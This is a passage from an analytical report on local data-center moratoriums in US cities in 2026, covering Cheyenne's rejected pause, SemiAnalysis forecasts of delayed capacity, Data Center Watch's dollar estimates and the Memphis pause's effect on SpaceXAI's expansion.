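Seattle's law is much narrower on paper, but it was aimed at specific inquiries totaling up to 369 MW. Nashville's pause covered the one project that mattered to the pause's supporters. Tulsa's covered all new construction but exempted the only large project still seeking approvals. Although the August definition is broad, the Memphis pause looks more like Tulsa's than Seattle's in terms of the known projects it could delay.

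The city with the most proposed construction left to restrict was Cheyenne, and its council voted against a pause.

### Cheyenne votes down a pause

Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, has more than a dozen data centers, and by some estimates companies might build another 40 to 70. WyoFile reported that current plans in the region could require double or triple the electricity the whole state uses. Some of those sites are outside the city, so a city pause wouldn't have applied to all of them.

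In Cheyenne, Councilman Mark Moody proposed a 12-month pause on new data centers that would have exempted existing ones and those under construction. Staff would have used the year to study the effects on the environment, electricity rates, the grid, water and public welfare, according to Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026). "I'm not against data centers," Moody said, but he asked how the city could expand if data centers surrounded it.

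The council rejected the proposal on May 26, after hours of testimony. WyoFile, Wyoming Public Media and KGAB's *Cheyenne City Council Votes Against Data Center Moratorium* reported the vote as 8-1, with only Moody in favor. Meadows (2026) reported it as 9-1 in *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium*, perhaps because she counted the mayor.

Meadows found the speakers about evenly divided. Supporters of a pause talked about water, noise and property values, and several said they couldn't get answers about what was coming. Michelle Cobb, who works in construction and said she had profited from data centers, still wanted a pause and a large buffer zone around homes.

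About a dozen union workers spoke against the pause. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, said he and his colleagues had worked in another state, away from their families, "until Meta ramped up and brought all of us home." Marcie Kindred of the state AFL-CIO, a labor federation, said a pause would force workers to travel for work again within months. She added that the unions weren't endorsing AI in general, and that its threat to workers should be fought in Washington.

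The unions' argument is stronger in Cheyenne than the jobs argument in many other cities, because the workers were describing jobs they already had. But the proposal exempted projects under construction, so Meta's site could have kept employing them. They would have lost work during a one-year pause only if their current projects ended before new ones could start, or if companies decided not to build there. One resident objected that the workers would leave anyway when construction ended. That is probably true of many of them, though two data center employees testified that the industry had given them lasting careers in the city.

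Some council members who voted no said that earlier studies and testimony had already answered the questions. Mark Rinne, who also voted no, asked why taxpayers should fund a study when the city had 14 years of experience with data centers. Mayor Patrick Collins has testified that data centers use 1.48% of the city's water and that planned ones would raise the share to 3%. Those figures are reassuring about water, but they don't cover noise, electricity rates or how much land the industry should occupy.

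Ken Esquibel argued that opponents should take their case to the state capitol because the state, not Cheyenne, sets tax exemptions, handles environmental concerns and permits large industrial sites. In Memphis, Rhonda Logan also stressed how little the city controlled, but she pointed to its power over land use. Cheyenne has that power too, and at the same meeting its council advanced a zoning change for two business parks. State Representative Daniel Singh, who supported the pause, referred to that power when he told the council that zoning exists to protect residential areas.

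Jeff White objected on principle to a moratorium on one kind of business. Larry Wolfe thought the city should demand more from the companies, whose contributions he called "chump change", and Michelle Aldrich doubted that a year's delay would make skeptics more comfortable. Heather Madrid, who is running a petition for a pause of 12 to 18 months, told KGAB that the council had also cited a lack of staff. A staff shortage would be a reason not to promise a study, but also a reason for the city to be careful about approving dozens of projects at once.

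### Whether host cities find it harder to pause

A pause is likely to meet resistance in a host city, which has tax revenue to protect, workers who can testify about their jobs, and officials who approved the earlier projects and may not want to call them a mistake. All of these except the testimony from workers appeared in some form in Memphis, where the long pause failed, and they were also present in Cheyenne.

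Hillsboro's case suggests that they aren't decisive. The city has 34 data centers, the most of any city in Oregon, and had recently approved tax exemptions for 15 developments related to new or existing ones (OPB, *Hillsboro mayor's absence looms large in heated data center discussions*, 2026). Its council still voted unanimously for a pause on July 27, becoming the first in the state to do so (Bartholomew, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*, 2026). Aurora's vote was 10-1. Denver, with roughly 50 data centers in its area, unanimously adopted a one-year pause a week before Cheyenne refused one.

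Union opposition doesn't necessarily prevent a pause either. In Lansing, Michigan, the council passed one 7-1 despite a warning that it could hurt the economy from a representative of a local in the same national union as Miles's.

The amount of construction still to come may better explain Cheyenne. A pause costs the local industry little if the big projects already have their permits, but potentially a great deal if dozens are waiting for approval. That would explain why so many workers came out. It doesn't explain Memphis, where the pause didn't affect SpaceXAI's known projects, yet the council still split evenly over a longer one.

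These few cases can disprove the claim that host cities won't pause, but they can't show whether hosts are less likely to pause than other places. Cheyenne is in the comparison because it rejected a pause, so it can't show how often hosts reject them. Rejections are rare everywhere. Adhikari counted nine in 2026, including Little Rock and Tallahassee, against 270 adoptions. Such a count would probably also record Memphis as an adoption and leave out the defeat of the longer pause.

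The cities in the table are also unusual in other ways. Most are large, and most received news coverage from outside their area. Three-quarters of the pauses they adopted have a reported exemption, compared with 23% of the texts in *Moratorium Nation*, and a quarter use a numerical size limit for at least part of the city. Their councils probably had more legal help than a rural township does.

Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, is missing from the list of votes for a different reason. *Moratorium Nation* reports that the county concluded it couldn't legally impose a pause, because Virginia's courts have held that local governments lack that power. A fair test of whether host cities are more reluctant to pause would take every city above some level of operating data center capacity, in states that allow pauses, and compare them with similar cities that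 have few data centers. It would include cities where nobody proposed a pause, because the clearest sign of reluctance might be councils that never vote on one, which a list of votes can't show.

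## Whether local pauses slow data center construction

Local pauses had delayed little data center construction by the fall of 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware reported on October 18 that the firm had found about 21 GW of planned data centers in areas with a moratorium. Only three of those projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to open late. That is about a ninth of the planned capacity in those areas and about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to come online nationwide in 2027.

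These numbers are a forecast, although the headline said that the bans "have only delayed" three projects.

### How SemiAnalysis measured delay

SemiAnalysis estimates when each data center will open, using permit filings and satellite images, and revises the dates as work proceeds. In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explained in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the firm leaves out projects it thinks are unlikely to happen. One was a 5 GW campus whose developer's website had little on it except a "Contact Us" button.

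Under this approach, a pause delays a project only if it covers the site, withholds an approval the project still needs, and lasts past the date the project needs that approval. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) wrote in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the capacity in restricted areas was already protected or wouldn't need the approval until after the pause ended.

A count of delayed projects made during the first term of most pauses will probably turn out too low, because local governments can extend the pauses. Suppose a county adopts a one-year pause, and a 300 MW project there will need its building permit in 14 months. The project counts as on time, but if the county extends the pause by six months, the project will be four months late. Charlotte's extension shows how easily this can happen.

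The firm's estimate of delayed capacity rose from 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW in September to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW a month later. New pauses may explain the increase, or the later figure may include state orders as well as local ones. Tom's Hardware noted that the later figure excluded a Texas permit freeze, which suggests that the firm counted some other state measures.

The study would also miss some effects. A company that rules out a city because of a pause never files anything there, so it has no opening date to postpone. If a company moves its project to the next county and opens on schedule, the first county loses the project but the national delay doesn't grow. And because SemiAnalysis excludes speculative proposals, the study wouldn't count the loss of one to a pause. Some early proposals are real, but the exclusion is usually sensible. In April, companies had asked to connect more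 than 410 GW of large new loads to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is about 85 GW, and most of those projects will never be built.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, and it had publicly defended a high forecast for 2027 before it published these numbers. But its customers pay for accuracy, and a project-by-project check is better evidence than a count of laws. Many early moratoriums were in places where hardly anyone planned to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and at most early proposals, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW planned.

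Local opposition can cause long delays without a moratorium. Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico, needed air permits for its power plants and a new gas pipeline. Residents and environmental groups fought both, and about 7,155 public comments contributed to a longer review of the air permits. The state also refused to let the pipeline cross its land. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of the opening to 2029, though Oracle had told investors to expect the first half of 2027. A study limited to moratoriums would leave out this kind of delay.

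### Where the $64 billion came from

In August 2026, the law firm McGuireWoods told clients in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, "blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion in projects."

The $64 billion figure was more than a year old. It comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025. Opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to the consulting firm Exponent (2025). Few moratoriums existed then. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, used Bommarito's data to show that governments adopted 8 in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. The laws McGuireWoods described therefore can't have blocked or delayed most of the $64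 billion in projects.

Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, didn't claim that they had. It counted projects that ran into permitting or regulatory trouble, mainly because of organized activists, and warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape." Power supply, incentives and the market matter too. It has since published much higher totals:

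| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| Original report, to March 2025 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion, in at least 75 projects |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion |

The second and fourth figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* and *Q1 2026*, respectively. The annual total comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The newest figure comes from the Bloomberg and Los Angeles Times headlines that Data Center Watch listed in September.

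The total fell by almost half in the spring of 2026, while moratoriums were increasing rapidly. It probably rises and falls with a few very large projects. Project Jupiter alone is worth $165 billion, more than the total for 2025.

Dollars are also hard to compare with gigawatts. Data Center Watch's figures for the two quarters of 2026 add up to $198 billion. A proposed 800 MW data center in Janesville, Wisconsin, would cost $8 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. The second figure is probably higher because it includes the chips. At those rates, $198 billion would pay for 5 to 20 GW, which is still two to nine times what SemiAnalysis expects moratoriums to delay. But Data Center Watch also counts rejected rezonings, lawsuits and withdrawn proposals, including early ones that SemiAnalysis would ignore,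 so its figures are better evidence of how much opposition developers face than of how pauses affect construction.

In a third estimate, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 to be delayed by power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition, Hiar reported that February in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) added that Sightline was tracking nine canceled projects and expected moratorium proposals to raise the risk of more cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline's data included too many speculative projects and missed much of the actual construction. They said the two biggest cloud companies alone were building more than the 5 GW Sightline had found under way nationwide.

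### Why the effect may be larger in 2028

Most pauses came too late to affect the capacity due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues estimate that builders have already started about three-quarters of that capacity in the 20 leading states. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses.

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028, and builders haven't started most of it. A large project can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, so many of the companies that faced a moratorium in 2026 were planning to open in 2028 or later. It is too early to know how many of them a pause will delay.

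State governments can probably slow data center construction more than cities can, because a developer can avoid a city's pause by building just outside the city limits but has to leave the state to avoid a statewide one. New York's pause on environmental permits has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Davis and Olson cite. Texas, which accounts for almost 30% of the capacity forecast for 2028, stopped issuing certain environmental permits on September 21, in addition to an audit of grid connections.

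The freeze could have been short under Governor Greg Abbott. His challenger, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections, and Barkin and colleagues estimated that this could extend the freeze to eight months or nearly a year. Khanna (2026) wrote in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, that Democrats then won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or restrict data centers.

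Khanna expects the AI buildout to survive, "but more slowly and expensively." SemiAnalysis calls 2027 "the year of acceleration." Both could be right, because construction could speed up in 2027 and still be slower than it would have been without the opposition. Nobody has a good estimate of how much faster it would be without the opposition.

### What a short delay costs a developer

Even when a pause doesn't change a project's opening date, it can make development more expensive. Aton wrote that the growing variety of local rules makes projects slower and more expensive, and that lobbying hundreds of governments is complicated for companies. The law firm WilmerHale now advises developers to check for possible moratoriums before they choose a site. *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026), a guide from the law firm Torys, recommends land contracts with longer inspection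 periods and a right to cancel if the zoning isn't approved. These terms pass some of the risk to landowners, who may keep a parcel off the market for months and then lose the sale.

Some people in the industry go further and treat a pause as a ban. Breana Wheeler, who runs operations for the green building standard BREEAM USA, said in Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* that "in the context of speed to market, it might as well be a ban." Wheeler isn't a developer and was defending moratoriums against the charge that they are mere NIMBYism, so she was describing how the industry sees them rather than complaining about them.

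The argument is strongest for a company like SpaceXAI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, so a 135-day delay to a similar site would postpone about $5.5 billion in rent, and the tenant might sign with someone else. The argument is much weaker for a developer that has just bought land and expects to open in four years. The developer can do engineering work and wait for its grid connection during the pause, and may lose no time.

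Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned in the same article that a state that adopts a moratorium would lose investment, jobs and tax revenue to "nearby areas." Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, also argues in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that the investment relocates. Relocation hurts the place that pauses, but the more easily projects move, the less local pauses can slow construction nationally. The industry's warnings about relocation therefore weaken its warnings about a national slowdown.

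### Whether gigawatts are the right measure

Brookings agrees that moratoriums "will not slow the national momentum" behind projects already under way. It argues that a pause works only if governments use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together. It expects the protests to continue otherwise.

Estimates of how data centers affect air, water and electricity bills vary widely, partly because companies don't disclose the relevant information. A pause doesn't require anyone to release it. Some cities have made progress anyway, such as Seattle with its permit checklist and Charlotte with its research report, though neither step produced a rule by itself.

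Supporters of pauses could accept all of SemiAnalysis's figures and reply that they wanted better rules, not less data center capacity. San Angelo, Texas, for example, requires closed-loop cooling and limits a data center's yearly water intake to 3% of the volume in the loop, according to Iceotope. A data center that met those rules could open on time and use far less water than one with evaporative cooling. Residents would have gained something they cared about, but a study of delays would show no effect.

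If rules are the aim, the test of a pause is what was in force when it ended. The results so far are mixed:

| Place | How the pause ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | Expired after 133 days | A size limit, distance requirements and public hearings, passed the same night as the pause |
| Aurora, Illinois | Ended after one extension | Permanent standards, among the strictest in the state |
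| Groton, Connecticut | Ran for a year | A ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet |
| Monterey Park, California | Voters decided the issue | A permanent citywide ban |
| Hill County, Texas | Commissioners rescinded it after two weeks | A development checklist |
| Minneapolis | Expired after six months | No new rules yet; a hearing on December 14 |

Four of the six places ended up with much stricter laws. Monterey Park's council first adopted a 45-day pause over a proposed 49.9 MW data center, even though the developer had withdrawn the proposal. Hill County settled for a checklist, which is weaker than zoning, but Texas counties generally have no zoning power.

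These places made the news, so they may not be typical. The published totals count pauses but not the rules that followed, so the share of pauses that led to better rules is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the pauses contributed. San Antonio wrote its rules without a pause, and Nashville's rules were ready before its pause began. A pause does stop companies from filing early under the old rules, which matters most where a city expects applications and needs months to finish drafting. Writing from the developer's side, WilmerHale says the requirements adopted during a pause may matter more than the pause itself because they govern every project afterward.

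Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis seem fairly relaxed about such requirements. They worry less about politicians who want conditions than about those who want a halt, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling design and then build. These changes may be expensive, but they are roughly what many supporters of a pause say they want.

### How much of SpaceXAI's expansion Memphis could delay

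The Memphis pause can delay only construction that still needs the city's approval. It can't delay Colossus 1, the finished parts of Colossus 2, or anything in Southaven. The main building in doubt is Minihard. Epoch AI expects the Colossus 2 campus to grow from 946 MW to about 1,530 MW in early 2027, and Minihard should account for most of that increase. The estimates below depend on whether Minihard has all its permits and whether SpaceXAI wanted to start anything else in the city.

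| Assumption | 135-day pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Known buildings have their permits, and SpaceXAI plans no others in Memphis | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Minihard still needs a permit that the city withholds | About 440 to 580 MW, up to 135 days late | About 440 to 580 MW, up to a year late |
| SpaceXAI would have applied for new buildings in Memphis at its recent rate of growth | About 370 MW of applications held up | About 1,000 MW of applications held up |

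The first row is the most likely. Cardozo reported that the city had already approved the Colossus 2 complex's permits, and no other SpaceXAI project in Memphis was publicly known in October. If that row is correct, the longer pause would have delayed no more of the company's known expansion than the shorter one.

The lower figure for Minihard in the second row comes from the number of processors the company reportedly plans to install, and the higher one comes from Epoch AI's forecast for the campus. The pause would delay the whole building only if the missing permit were essential, such as one for its substation.

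The third row is closer to an upper limit. SpaceX's computing capacity grew by 1 GW in the year to June 2026, nearly all of it around Memphis. The estimate assumes that the company would have kept applying to add capacity at that rate, all of it inside the city. Some of the recent growth was in Southaven, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even 370 MW is about 1% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects nationwide in 2027.

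The first phase of Colossus 1 took 131 days. If SpaceXAI had been ready to start a similar building on October 21, with permits issued immediately, it could have finished around March 1, 2027. The 135-day pause would move that to mid-July, and a one-year pause to late February 2028. If the company built on its land in Southaven instead, it might lose only the time needed for new plans and Mississippi permits.
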